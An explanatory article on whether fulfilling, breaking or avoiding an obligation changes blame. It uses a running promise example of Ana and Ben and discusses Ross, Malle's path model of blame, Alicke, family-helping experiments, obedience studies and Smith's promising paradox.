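# Does fulfilling, breaking or avoiding an obligation change blame?

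## What can a person do about an obligation, and what is blame?

An obligation, or duty, is something a person morally must do, such as keep a promise or repay a debt. Once a duty applies, a person can fulfill it or fail to. But people often foresee a duty, which gives them more options. They can prevent it from arising, make themselves unable to fulfill it, avoid finding out about it, or follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Moral philosophers argue over how much blame such conduct deserves, and psychologists measure how much people actually blame others for it.

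### What a duty is

A duty is more than a good reason for doing something. In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, Dill and Darwall illustrate this with an act utilitarian, who thinks people must always do whatever has the best consequences overall, and a critic. Both accept that a certain act would do the most good, although the agent would suffer serious harm and might die. They can even agree that moral reasons favour the act over every alternative, and still disagree about whether it would be wrong not to do it. So "duty" cannot just mean "what there is most moral reason to do". Dill and Darwall think the missing element is accountability. On their account, an act is wrong exactly when anyone, the agent included, could justifiably blame the agent for doing it without an excuse, and a duty is whatever it would be wrong not to do. Cruft, in *What are Duties?*, also looks to other people's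 reactions, and holds that someone who wills against a duty deserves a distinctive loss of respect that someone who merely wills against a good reason does not.

If Dill and Darwall are right, part of what "duty" means is that blame is justified when someone breaks a duty without an excuse. Their definition leaves open whether a particular person who broke a duty is to blame, and it does not predict whom people will blame in practice.

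Promises are convenient examples because it is easy to tell who owes what to whom. Suppose Ana has promised Ben that she will drive him home from the station if he asks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), this kind of duty differs from, say, the duty not to harm people. Ana did not have to make the promise, and she owes the lift to Ben alone.

Now suppose that on her way to the station Ana stops to take an injured cyclist to hospital after a road accident, so Ben has to walk. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, used a similar case to separate two ideas. A prima facie duty is one that a person would have to carry out if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. "Duty proper" is what a person must do all things considered, so it depends on everything of moral importance in the situation. Ana has a prima facie duty to drive Ben and another to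 help the cyclist, and the second outweighs the first. Ross apologised for the term "prima facie", Latin for "at first sight", because he did not mean that the duty might turn out to be an illusion. His list of prima facie duties includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. He offered no formula for ranking them in a given case and thought people had to rely on careful judgement, which could be mistaken.

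Ross thought that a duty can still hold even when breaking it would do slightly more good. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, he thought the promise should be kept. Even a person who rightly breaks a promise to relieve someone's distress feels compunction, though not shame, and ought to make it up somehow to the promisee. Ana did the right thing at the roadside, but she still owes Ben something, perhaps an explanation and the next lift.

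Ana's duty to drive also depends on Ben's asking. A conditional obligation applies only if some condition, called its trigger, holds. (Ross sometimes used "conditional duty" differently, to mean a prima facie duty, which can be outweighed. The accident outweighs Ana's duty to drive, but if Ben never asks, she has no duty to drive at all.) Logicians have found conditional obligations awkward to formalise, but lawyers handle them routinely. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, calls a trigger a "suspensive condition", an uncertain future event that must occur before a contract or an obligation takes effect. The event cannot lie wholly within the discretion of the person bound, so an undertaking to sell "if I decide to sell" creates no obligation.

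The same rules cover people who tamper with triggers. In one of UNIDROIT's illustrations, a company agrees to license software to a customer if an independent engineer approves it, regrets the bargain, and bribes the engineer to withhold approval. The company cannot then rely on the missing approval and must license the software if the customer asks. But a party generally does not have to make every reasonable effort to bring the trigger about. By analogy, Ana would not have to remind Ben to ask, but she could not in good faith stop him from asking. These rules determine who must perform a contract, but not how much anyone is to blame.

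### What Ana can do

Suppose Ben's train arrives at six, and his message, if he manages to send one, asks for "a lift from the station". Ana has at least these options.

| What happens | Term | What becomes of the duty to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks and Ana drives him home | Fulfilling, or discharging | It is in force and she meets it |
| Ben asks and Ana refuses | Violating | It is in force and she does not meet it |
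| Ana stays out of reach so that Ben cannot ask | Forestalling | It never comes into force |
| Ana lends her car away that morning, and Ben then asks | Self-disabling | She can no longer meet it |
| Ben sends the message; Ana guesses what it is and leaves it unread | Wilful ignorance | Ben has asked, but Ana does not know for certain |
| Ben asks and Ana drives him half way | Using a loophole | She gives him "a lift from the station" and he is still not home |
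| Ana asks Ben to let her off, and he agrees | Release | Ben has ended it |

Avoidance covers forestalling, self-disabling, wilful ignorance and the use of loopholes. In each, Ana gets out of driving Ben home without openly refusing. Whether something counts as avoidance depends partly on her purpose. If her phone dies in her pocket, Ben is just as stranded, but Ana has not avoided anything. Lending the car is less clear-cut. Ana has no car at six either way, but she might have lent it to escape the drive or to help a neighbour without thinking of Ben.

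Using a loophole is harder to count as avoidance than the other forms, because Ana has arguably just broken her promise. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, describe a woman who agrees with a friend that it would be nice to have a drink and says she will be in front of the pub at eight. If she turns up at 8.00 and leaves at 8.01, she has done what she said but still wronged him. They argue that every valid promise has a point, which is the reason the promisor conveys, in making the promise, for doing the promised thing for the promisee's sake. The promisor must do the promised thing in a way that serves this point, or do something else that clearly serves it at least as well. The point of Ana's promise was to get Ben home, so on this account she breaks it by giving him a lift only half-way, whatever the wording of his message.

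A person who violates an obligation may still have duties afterwards. Riedener and Schwind observe that a broken promise can leave duties to apologise, to repair the damage, and sometimes to do the next best thing. A father who promised his children not to smoke, but smoked at a party, must still not smoke the next day. If Ana refuses at six and Ben is still on the platform at seven, she should probably go and fetch him.

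Release differs from other ways of getting out of the drive because Ben decides whether Ana can stay at home. On the common understanding, which Ronquist describes in *Conventionalism and the wrong of promise breaking*, only the promisee can release the promisor. Owens (2006), whose own example in *A simple theory of promising* is a promised lift home, thinks this power matters because people want promises partly for the right to decide what someone else will do, as well as wanting to know what that person will do. By promising, Ana gives Ben the decision about whether she must drive. She meets her obligation by leaving that decision with him, and she still does this when she asks for release, because he can say no.

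Warning someone that you won't keep a promise does not release you from it. Owens contrasts someone who merely predicts that he will join a demonstration with someone who promises to. The first can change his mind if he tells the organiser in good time, but the second is still obliged to go even if he gives notice. So if Ana writes at noon that she no longer feels like driving, she has been considerate, but she still has to drive unless Ben releases her.

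On this account, Ben has a complaint even when Ana forestalls. The duty to drive never came into force, but by making herself unreachable she took away the choice that her promise had given him. This complaint depends on Owens's theory being right. He contrasts it with a more common view, found in Hume and Scanlon, that promises serve people's interest in knowing what others will do. Someone who holds that view would locate the wrong in Ben's disappointed expectations instead. Ana can also do wrong in getting Ben to release her. If she pretends that her car has broken down, he agrees because he believes something false, and it is hard to see how the decision was really his.

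### What blame is

Blame is a judgement that a particular person is at fault for something. Researchers have not always distinguished it from other kinds of disapproval. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) found that experimenters had treated "bad", "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" as measures of the same thing, and proposed dividing moral judgements into four classes.

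Evaluations are judgements that something is good or bad. People can evaluate anything, such as judging it bad that Ben walked home in the rain, whoever caused it. The first signs of an evaluation appear in the brain within 300 to 600 milliseconds. Norm judgements are about what someone may, must or must not do, and typically concern intentional actions that have not happened yet, such as the judgement that Ana should not lend her car out today. Wrongness judgements identify past intentional actions that broke a moral norm, such as Ana's refusal. Blame judgements are about the person and draw on the most information. Someone deciding how much to blame Ana may consider whether she caused Ben's trouble, whether she meant to, and what her reasons were. If she did not mean to, they consider whether she could have prevented it and whether she was obliged to. The path model of blame, which Malle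 developed with colleagues, includes this question of obligation. Malle estimates that people need about 1,600 milliseconds to judge blame.

Malle treats judgements of character separately, as inferences from what a person did to what the person is like. These can differ from judgements of the act itself. In one experiment Malle describes, participants thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, but took the second as the stronger sign of a bad or abnormal character. Someone might likewise think Ana sly for leaving the message unread, but blame her no more for Ben's walk than if she had refused him. Punishment goes further than either judgement, since it involves doing something to Ana.

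These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. Malle reports a study of the trolley dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Asked whether switching was permissible, 65% of one group said yes. In a second group, 49% called the switch wrong after the fact, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" just meant "not permissible". In other studies, ratings of blame varied more with an act's outcome than ratings of wrongness did.

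Not every study finds such gaps. Malle cites one in which ratings of "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly the same for a range of violations, and another that found no average differences among five such terms. Malle suspects that the method explains these results. Participants judged acts already done and used rating scales throughout, which may have led them to read all the questions alike. This is a guess, which Malle more or less concedes by calling for a proper comparison. Many people probably do distinguish blame from wrongness, but a given questionnaire may not detect the difference.

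Confusion is more likely with avoidance than with plain refusal, because the act used to avoid the obligation is often harmless in itself, or even kind, like lending a neighbour a car. A participant asked how wrong it was for Ana to lend the car may think mainly about the loan. A participant asked how much blame Ana deserves for leaving Ben stranded will also think about her motives and the effect on Ben's evening. If the first gives a low number and the second a high one, they may still agree about the case.

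### Justification, excuse and a simple view

When Ana stopped for the cyclist, she had a justification for breaking her promise, meaning that breaking it was the right thing to do. Imagine instead that she has been up for three nights with a sick child, and when Ben's message arrives she snaps at him and goes to bed, although she could have driven safely. She was wrong to refuse, but most people would blame her less than if she had wanted to watch television. She has a partial excuse. An excuse reduces or removes a person's blame for an act that was still wrong.

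Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, attributes to Peter Strawson and R. Jay Wallace the view that an excuse shows there was no ill will or disregard behind an act, for example because the person didn't mean it or didn't understand what they were doing. Kelly objects that on this view an excused act only seems wrong, and that many familiar excuses do not fit. A parent under strain who shouts at a child, or a mistreated child who bullies a smaller one, acts on purpose and shows real disregard, yet we hesitate to blame them fully. If Kelly is right, the exhausted Ana can have deliberately treated Ben badly and still have some excuse. On the view Kelly rejects, whether Ana has an excuse depends only on whether her refusal showed disregard for him. Kelly's examples seem persuasive for partial excuses at least, since it is hard to believe that the parent did nothing wrong.

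Avoidance is a problem because it gives a person what would normally be a good defence. If Ana stayed out of reach, Ben never asked her. If she lent out her car, she could not drive, and if she left the message unread, she can say that she did not know. Ross allowed that a person is not to blame for doing what seems to be her duty on the evidence she has, if she does it for that reason, even if fuller knowledge would have shown that she should have done something else. We don't usually blame people who offer the same defences because their phones died or their cars were stolen, but Ana herself brought about the facts that she offers as a defence.

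On a simple view, fulfilling a duty mitigates blame and avoiding one aggravates it. This is appealing because a person who fulfils a duty seems to take it seriously, while a person who dodges one seems to have planned not to. But the view needs more detail before anyone can test it. If Ana drives Ben home and nothing goes wrong, there is no blame to mitigate, so the first half must concern cases in which doing one's duty has a bad effect, as when Ana lets her sister down in order to collect Ben. For the second half, we also need to know what avoidance is being compared with. Someone could think that Ana deserves more blame for lending out her car to avoid driving Ben than for having it stolen, but less than for refusing him to his face.

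## Does fulfilling a duty lower blame, and breaking it raise blame?

Suppose Ana misses the birthday dinner her sister has made for her because she is driving Ben home. On the simple view, her sister should blame her less than if she had missed it to watch television at home. Now suppose Ana goes to the dinner because she has forgotten about Ben. He should blame her more than he blames the other drivers who passed the station that evening, because only Ana had promised to collect him. The path model of blame makes both predictions, although the duty affects the judgement at a different point in each case.

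### How a duty enters into blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes people as arriving at blame by answering a series of questions, where each answer determines what they need to know next. When Ana misses a dinner held for her, her sister first notices that this goes against a norm. Next she looks for someone who caused it. If a flood has closed the road, she may be upset, but she has nobody to blame. If Ana caused it, her sister wants to know whether Ana missed the dinner on purpose.

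If Ana stayed away on purpose, her sister considers her reasons. She blames Ana very little if she thinks the reasons justified staying away, and a great deal if she thinks they didn't. Malle and colleagues write that people blame an agent less if, for example, the agent wanted to serve a greater good or believed they were under threat and had a right to defend themselves, and more if the agent's aims were selfish or vengeful. They do not list keeping a promise, but it could plainly justify missing a dinner, and they allow that what counts as a justification varies with a community's norms and the agent's role.

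The reasons that matter here are Ana's own, meaning what she wanted and believed. If her sister finds out that Ana had been dreading the dinner and was delighted to have a promise to keep, the promise will probably reduce Ana's blame by less. So on the path model, fulfilling a duty lowers blame only if the person judging thinks that the agent acted because of the duty and that the duty was important enough to justify the harm.

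Ben's case is different because Ana forgot him and did not mean to leave him stranded. When harm is unintentional, people consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and whether she had the capacity to prevent it. Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm as well as being physically able to stop it. According to the model, people blame the agent only if they think she had both. The other drivers could have given Ben a lift but had no obligation to. Ana had the obligation, and she could have set an alarm. (Whether people excuse someone who has made herself unable to do her duty is a separate question.)

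People don't have to work through all this every time. *A Theory of Blame* gives the example of a remark that a man forgot his wife's birthday. "Forgot" conveys that he didn't do it on purpose, and "wife" conveys that he ought to have remembered. Malle and colleagues think people generally judge obligation before capacity, because knowing someone's role is often enough to establish what he should have done, while working out what he could have done takes more information. But the two are not wholly independent, since knowing about a danger may give someone a duty to take special care.

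A duty can also determine whether there is anything to blame someone for, as with omissions. Many people fail to help a given victim of a car crash, but most of them violate no norm, because they were elsewhere or had no reason to stop. People may excuse a driver at the scene who could not see the injured woman, because he could not have known to help. They are less likely to excuse a police officer, whose job includes looking for victims. Duties also matter when someone else does the harm. A dog owner can be to blame when the dog bites a child in the park, and a parent when a young child breaks something, because they should have prevented it and could have. A parent has no such obligation regarding what a grown-up child does at work.

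### What the experiments on blame support

Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the questions by giving participants bare descriptions of bad events and letting them ask whatever they liked. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked what or who had caused it. Once they knew a person had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and once they knew it was intentional, they asked for the reasons. In a second version, the experimenters offered information in varying order, and participants accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

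These results are good evidence about intentions and reasons, but weaker evidence about duties. After learning that an event was unintentional, participants often asked whether the agent could or should have prevented it, but they also asked about background details and other people who might have been involved. "Preventable" also combines obligation with capacity. Malle and colleagues concede that little direct evidence on obligation exists, because most experimenters use stories in which the agent obviously had an obligation.

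They do cite a few exceptions. Hamilton (1986) reported that participants thought people in higher positions had stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes, and blamed them more when those outcomes occurred. Other researchers found that roles in organisations had similar effects when it was unclear who had caused a problem, and when people judged someone for harm another person had done. But a manager usually has more power than a clerk to prevent bad outcomes. Unless the experimenter separates power from duty, some of the extra blame may be for failing to use that power rather than for breaking a duty.

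An experiment by Fincham and Shultz (1981) has a similar problem. A prankster hides someone's ring in a shampoo bottle, and the ring ends up down the drain. When the ring slipped out of the prankster's own hands, participants rated the prankster's blame at 7.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 7.2 when another person used the shampoo and lost the ring in an accident the prankster could have foreseen. It was 5.6 when the other person lost the ring on purpose or in a way the prankster could not have foreseen. Malle and colleagues reinterpret the experiment, explaining the difference by saying that the prankster was obliged and able to take precautions only against a foreseeable accident. That seems right, but their explanation relies on foresight as much as on duty, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

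### Does blame come first?

In the path model, people consider the evidence and then blame. Alicke has proposed nearly the opposite in the culpable control model, in which people react at once to the agent, the behaviour and the outcome, and a negative reaction makes them want to blame someone. That desire then distorts how they judge what the agent caused, intended or could have foreseen. If Alicke is right, Ana's sister may be so annoyed about the dinner that she decides the promise to Ben was only a pretext. The promise would help Ana mainly by making her seem nicer from the start.

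In Alicke's best-known experiment (1992), participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding. Those who read that he was hurrying home to hide cocaine thought he had caused the accident to a greater extent than those who read that he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. In a later experiment by Alicke and Zell, participants blamed a dislikeable man more than a likeable one for accidentally punching a woman during a fight. The man was made dislikeable by details that had nothing to do with the punch, such as being rude to a policeman earlier that day.

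Malle and colleagues, defending their own theory, reply that participants might have drawn sensible conclusions from these details. Someone hiding drugs may drive faster and pay less attention than someone hiding a present, and a man who has been pushy all day is perhaps less likely to have joined a fight with good intentions. This is possible, but it remains a guess because the experimenters did not measure what participants inferred. Alicke's explanation, that participants wanted to blame the person, is also a guess.

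Another series of experiments by Alicke and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Participants read about a homeowner who shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. They blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend, collecting some clothes for her. Some of the experiments also included a group who learned nothing about the victim. Compared with this group, participants who read about the burglar blamed the homeowner less, while those who read about the boyfriend typically did not blame him significantly more. A desire to blame someone for a terrible outcome would not explain why learning about the burglar reduced blame.

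Monroe and Malle tested the two theories more directly by having people revise their judgements. In four studies, participants read a short description and judged how much blame someone deserved. They then learned something new, such as whether the act was intentional, whether the agent had a good or bad reason, or whether the harm was preventable, and could change their rating. Participants lowered their ratings about as much in response to mitigating information as they raised them in response to aggravating information, whereas people who want to blame should raise a low rating readily and be slow to lower a high one. Their revised ratings also averaged the same as those of a control group who received all the information at once. This is what one would expect if they had considered the new facts on their merits.

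Participants took longer to revise their judgement when new information made them switch between the path model's branches for intentional and unintentional acts. Most people who read that Eric broke Monica's arm assume it was an accident. They responded more slowly to a reason for breaking it, which implies that he meant to, than to information about whether he could have avoided it. The delay remained when such switches were much more common than other cases, so surprise does not seem to explain it.

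These results probably don't rule out Alicke's view in every case, but they are strong evidence against a general tendency to hold on to blame.

They also suggest that Ana's sister will blame her less when she learns about the promise, even if she is already angry. This is an extrapolation, because the good reasons in these studies were not specifically duties.

### Helping relatives and helping strangers

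McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, studied duties more directly. They assumed that people have a special obligation to help relatives but not strangers. In one story, John notices someone moving into a flat down the hall and helps her carry in her furniture. Some participants read that she was a stranger, and others that she was a cousin he had not seen or spoken to in years. The researchers made the relatives distant so that participants would not suppose John was returning past favours.

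Study 1 had 209 American participants, who each read eight stories. In half of the stories, only one person needed help. In the other half, a stranger and a relative both needed help, and the agent helped only one of them. Participants rated how morally good or bad the agent was as a person, from 1 to 7. When only one person needed help, agents who helped a stranger got 6.27 on average and agents who helped a relative got 6.07. When both needed help, the order reversed. Agents who helped the stranger instead of their relative got 4.91, and agents who helped their relative instead of the stranger got 5.35. Ratings of trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

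Later studies added stories in which the agent helped nobody, such as one where John stays in his flat and plays video games. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the stranger and the second is for the relative. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Study | Participants | Scale for moral goodness | Only one needs help and gets it | Both need help and this one gets it | Only one needs help and doesn't get it |
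|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 1 to 7 | 6.27 / 6.07 | 4.91 / 5.35 | not included |
| 2 | 193 | 1 to 5 | 4.24 / 4.02 | 3.07 / 3.38 | not included |
| 3 | 304 | 1 to 5 | 4.24 / 4.14* | 3.02 / 3.45 | 2.21 / 2.06 |
| 4 | 305 | 1 to 9 | 7.73 / 7.63* | 5.80 / 6.35 | 4.80 / 4.28 |
| 5, ordinary situations | 192 | 1 to 7 | 6.22 / 6.05* | 4.56 / 5.33 | 3.81 / 3.34 |
| 5, roles requiring impartiality | 196 | 1 to 7 | 6.05 / 5.75 | 4.65 / 4.30 | 3.32 / 3.33* |

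The penalty for neglecting a relative is more dependable than the extra credit for helping a stranger. In ordinary situations, participants always thought worse of an agent who passed over or simply ignored a relative than of one who did the same to a stranger. The extra credit for helping a stranger was small in Studies 1 and 2 and not significant in Studies 3 and 4 or the ordinary situations of Study 5, but it appeared in a meta-analysis of all the studies.

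Agents' scores depended more on what they did instead of helping than on whether the person they neglected was a relative. In Study 4, agents who neglected a relative to help a stranger scored 5.80, while those who neglected a relative and did nothing useful scored 4.28, although both had neglected the same supposed duty. This fits the path model, since helping someone else is a better reason for neglecting a cousin than playing video games is.

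Study 5 included roles that require impartiality. Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students, a stranger and her cousin's daughter, who each want to meet on their only day off to talk about graduate school. Here, participants thought better of Debbie if she chose the stranger (4.65) than if she chose her relative (4.30). If only one student wrote and Debbie refused to meet, it made no difference to their judgment whether that student was the stranger or the relative. Participants therefore seem to have thought that a professor's duties to her students limit what she may do for her family, and were not simply applying a rule that family comes first.

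To check whether obligations explained the ratings, the researchers asked participants in Study 4 to rate how far each agent had violated or fulfilled an obligation, from 1 (completely violated) to 9 (completely fulfilled), with 5 meaning neither. Agents who helped a relative got higher ratings than agents who helped a stranger, both when only one person needed help (6.89 against 6.52) and when both did (6.27 against 5.20). Agents who ignored a relative got lower ratings than agents who ignored a stranger (4.30 against 4.88). In Study 5, the pattern reversed for professors and others who had to be impartial, who got higher ratings for choosing a stranger over a relative than for the opposite choice.

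But some of these ratings are odd. An agent who helped a lone stranger received 6.52 for fulfilling an obligation, although the researchers say he had no special obligation to the stranger. An agent who passed over his cousin received 5.20, slightly on the "fulfilled" side. Participants may have thought everyone has some duty to help a neighbour, or they may have given a high rating to anyone who behaved well.

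McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, raised a similar objection to the earlier work. They thought it was unclear how participants would interpret "somewhat" fulfilling an obligation. Participants also rated obligation and character together, after reading how the story ended, so their impression of the agent might have affected their obligation ratings.

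In two new experiments with 1,310 participants in total, they therefore asked participants how strong the agent's obligation was before revealing whom he helped. Participants thought agents had stronger obligations to relatives than to strangers, and to siblings than to cousins. The moral ratings matched the earlier pattern. Agents who helped strangers seemed better than agents who helped relatives, but agents who helped a stranger instead of a relative, or a cousin instead of a sibling, seemed worse than agents who did the reverse.

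Differences in how strong participants judged obligations to be correlated more with what they inferred about the two people's relationship, such as how close they were and how often they had helped each other, than with how closely they thought the two were related by blood. Blood relationship may therefore not be the main source of these obligations. Participants who cared more about family and group loyalty saw stronger obligations to relatives, while those who cared more about helping everyone impartially saw stronger obligations to strangers.

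Differences in perceived obligation predicted individual participants' moral ratings only when the agent had to choose between two people. When only one person needed help, the gap a participant saw between the duty to a sibling and the duty to a stranger did not predict how much extra credit they gave for helping the stranger. This counts against the explanation McManus and colleagues had in mind, that people give less credit for helping relatives because they can't tell whether the agent wanted to help or merely felt he had to. So there is decent evidence that people think less of someone for passing over a person to whom he had a duty, but much weaker evidence that the duty is why helping a relative earns less credit.

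The participants rated goodness and trustworthiness, which in Malle's terms are judgements of character, so none of this is evidence about blame in the strict sense. The 2020 studies did not ask how much blame anyone deserved. In Study 2 the scale ran from "not at all good" to "extremely good", so participants could not rate an agent as bad. The stories also concerned small everyday favours, and the participants in the 2020 studies were all American. The researchers suspect that people in other cultures might see helping strangers as a waste of scarce resources.

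Other experiments suggest that a special relationship also matters in more serious situations. In one cited by McManus and colleagues, participants thought it more wrong to refuse bone marrow to a critically ill cousin than to a critically ill stranger. This finding is about wrongness, so it doesn't show how much people would blame the person who refused.

The family studies fit only part of the simple view. Neglecting a duty made people look worse, but fulfilling one earned them slightly less credit than helping someone they had no duty to help. (Some philosophers would go further and say that fulfilling a duty has no positive value.) This need not be a problem for the simple view in Ana's case, where fulfilling the duty also harms someone. A reason that earns little praise can still be an excellent defence against blame. Nobody would admire Ana much for driving Ben home as promised, but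 the promise might fully justify missing dinner.

### When carrying out a duty does harm

To test this directly, researchers would describe the same harm twice, once as the result of fulfilling a duty, such as keeping a promise, and once not, and ask how much blame the agent deserved. An experiment by Nadler and McDonnell, which Malle and colleagues describe, comes fairly close. Sam Norton keeps his garden shed full of oxygen tanks, which makes it dangerous, and an explosion there kills a teenager from the neighbourhood. Some participants read that Norton ran a business delivering medical equipment to people's homes, others that he was a football coach who illegally gave oxygen to his players, and others that he was caring for a daughter with a respiratory disease. Participants blamed the coach more, and the father less, than they blamed the businessman.

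The father was presumably doing his duty as a parent, and this time the participants did rate blame. But a father looking after a sick child is also loving and sympathetic, so it is hard to say how much the duty itself reduced blame. It would help to compare him with a man who stored oxygen for a stranger's sick child out of generosity. If people blamed that man just as little, a good purpose would be enough to explain the result.

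The case also fits the path model poorly. Norton did not intend the explosion, so under the model, participants should have considered whether he ought to have prevented it and could have, and his reasons for keeping the tanks should not have mattered. Malle and colleagues point out that a person's purpose in disregarding a serious risk also matters in American criminal law. Perhaps participants saw Norton as taking the risk on purpose, and so asked what justified it. On that reading, a duty can reduce blame even for an accident, if the person ran the risk to carry out the duty.

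Orders are another way in which people come to do harm as part of their duties. Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, surveyed random samples of about 600 people each in Washington, Moscow and Tokyo. They used four stories. A fertiliser factory dumps waste into a river, engineers fail to test a new car properly, a laboratory fails to test a drug for side effects, and a newspaper suppresses a report about pollution. The wrongdoer was either a subordinate or a middle-ranking superior, and he acted on his own initiative, went along with colleagues, or did what someone above him had told him to do. Respondents rated his responsibility from 0 to 100. These were the averages for the drug story, in which some customers went blind:

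| City | Wrongdoer | On his own | With colleagues | Under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Laboratory technician | 81.1 | 70.5 | 54.9 |
| Washington | Scientist in charge | 82.8 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| Moscow | Laboratory technician | 79.6 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| Moscow | Scientist in charge | 86.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| Tokyo | Laboratory technician | 80.0 | 68.7 | 47.3 |
| Tokyo | Scientist in charge | 88.0 | 74.9 | 77.5 |

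Orders reduced the technician's responsibility far more than the scientist's. Across the drug, car and factory stories, they lowered the subordinate's responsibility by about 19 to 37 points, depending on the story and the city, and the superior's by about 3 to 18. Respondents still held subordinates substantially responsible. The foreman who dumped waste on the plant manager's orders received a responsibility score of 73.2 in Washington, 63.6 in Moscow and 58.4 in Tokyo. In the newspaper story, orders made almost no difference in Washington or Moscow, possibly because respondents thought of reporters as professionals who should make up their own minds.

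The comparison between subordinates and superiors is not entirely fair. The foreman received a specific instruction to dump the waste, but when the manager was the wrongdoer, the vice president had only told him to save money. The manager had more discretion, so it is not surprising that people held him more responsible. Hamilton and Sanders accepted this difference because they thought it realistic, and orders in real organisations do become more general towards the top.

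These three stories don't settle whether orders reduced responsibility because obeying them was a duty. Hamilton and Sanders note that obedience can be a duty but conformity never is. Following orders usually reduced a subordinate's responsibility more than following colleagues did, as we would expect if respondents were giving the worker credit for doing his job. But going along with colleagues, which nobody has a duty to do, also reduced his responsibility. And respondents were more likely to say that a worker had acted "on his own" if he conformed than if he obeyed. They may have thought that a worker under orders had less choice, which would give him an excuse without making the order a justification. It is also doubtful whether an order to dump toxic waste creates a duty to do so. If it doesn't, the workers at most mistakenly believed that they were doing their duty.

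Ratings of responsibility are a poor substitute for ratings of blame here. Malle and colleagues leave responsibility out of the path model because researchers have used the word for causation, obligation, intention and blame itself. Someone who acts intentionally and with a good justification is responsible for what he did but does not deserve blame. Ratings of responsibility have also changed less than ratings of blame in response to information about intentions, foresight and justification. So the reductions in responsibility that Hamilton and Sanders found could understate how much a real duty lowers blame. They could also reflect respondents' views of who caused the harm.

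*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes what happens when one party decides and another carries out the decision.

In the first experiment in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents*, one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig, another installed it, and a disastrous spill followed. Participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible. In the second experiment and a replication of it, participants gave the party that only carried out a decision some blame when the outcome was bad, but no praise for the same action when the outcome was good. Carrying out someone else's decision may therefore reduce responsibility without removing blame.

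Employees seem to get more favourable treatment in some other experiments. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) report earlier work in Germany and the United Arab Emirates in which a boss and an employee jointly carried out a company activity. Participants blamed the employee less than the boss for its consequences, and praised the employee more. The two sets of results are compatible, since an employee can get more praise than a boss and still not get much. But the extra praise suggests that participants were not just treating the employee as having less influence over the outcome, because that should have reduced praise as well as blame.

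People who do harm under orders may judge themselves more harshly than observers do, and may feel guilty even when most observers would hold the person who gave the orders more responsible. In five experiments reported in *Feelings of Culpability*, Malter, Kim and Metcalfe asked 1,490 participants to imagine being either a programmer deciding whether a self-driving car should spare its driver or pedestrians, or a mayor choosing a COVID-19 policy. Some made the decision themselves and others followed a superior's orders. According to *What Happens When You Just Follow Orders*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, those who followed orders felt worse about the same deaths than those who decided for themselves. The participants only imagined these situations, so their feelings may not match how people would judge themselves after a real one.

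## Does keeping a duty earn credit, or only avert a fault?

If Ana drives Ben home as she promised, she has done her duty, but it is less clear whether this counts in her favour. Keeping the promise may be a small moral achievement that she could set against her faults, or she may only have avoided the fault of leaving him at the station.

Philosophers discuss this in terms of deontic value, a number for how strongly the moral reasons count for or against an act. Saving a life has more deontic value than keeping a minor promise, so someone who can do only one of them should save the life. On the symmetric view, fulfilling a duty adds deontic value to an act, and violating a duty subtracts it. If Ana has promised Ben a lift, keeping the promise might add 10 to the value of driving him, and breaking it might take 10 from the value of staying at home. On the asymmetric view, breaking the promise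 still subtracts value but keeping it adds none, so driving Ben has the same value as it would if Ana had never promised.

On either view, once Ana has promised, she has an extra reason to drive Ben, because keeping the promise is better than breaking it. The views differ over what she should do before she promises. If keeping promises earns points, she has a reason to make promises just so she can keep them.

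The idea of an asymmetry goes back at least to 1939, when A. C. Ewing wrote that a person gets no positive credit for keeping a promise but negative credit for violating one. James Woodward argued in 1986 that the only reason to make a promise is whatever good would come of keeping it. Hurka's *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (2019) cites another remark of Ewing's, that we would often blame someone for not doing a duty but see nothing to admire if he did it.

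### Promises made for the sake of credit

In *A Paradox of Promising*, Smith (1997) argues against the symmetric view, which she once held. In her main example, Dean Baker has money for one temporary teaching post. If she gives the money to the Classics Department, the department will hold a fair search and hire her cousin, the best candidate available. But other departments need the post much more, so she ought to give the money to one of them. Baker would like her cousin to have a job, so she promises the money to Classics and then keeps her promise.

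Leaving promises aside, Smith assigns a value of 2 to giving Classics the money and 8 to giving it to another department. She then adds up the values for each of Baker's options, counting 10 points for keeping or breaking a promise.

| What Baker does | Symmetric view | Asymmetric view |
|---|---|---|
| Promises Classics the money and gives it to Classics | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Promises Classics the money and gives it to another department | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
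| Makes no promise and gives the money to Classics | 2 | 2 |
| Makes no promise and gives the money to another department | 8 | 8 |

On the symmetric view, Baker's scheme has the highest total value, so she is morally required, not just permitted, to make the promise and give the money to Classics. Smith calls this "bootstrapping" because the promise creates the value that makes it the right promise to make. If keeping a promise has no value, the problem disappears, and Baker should make no promise and fund a department that needs the money more.

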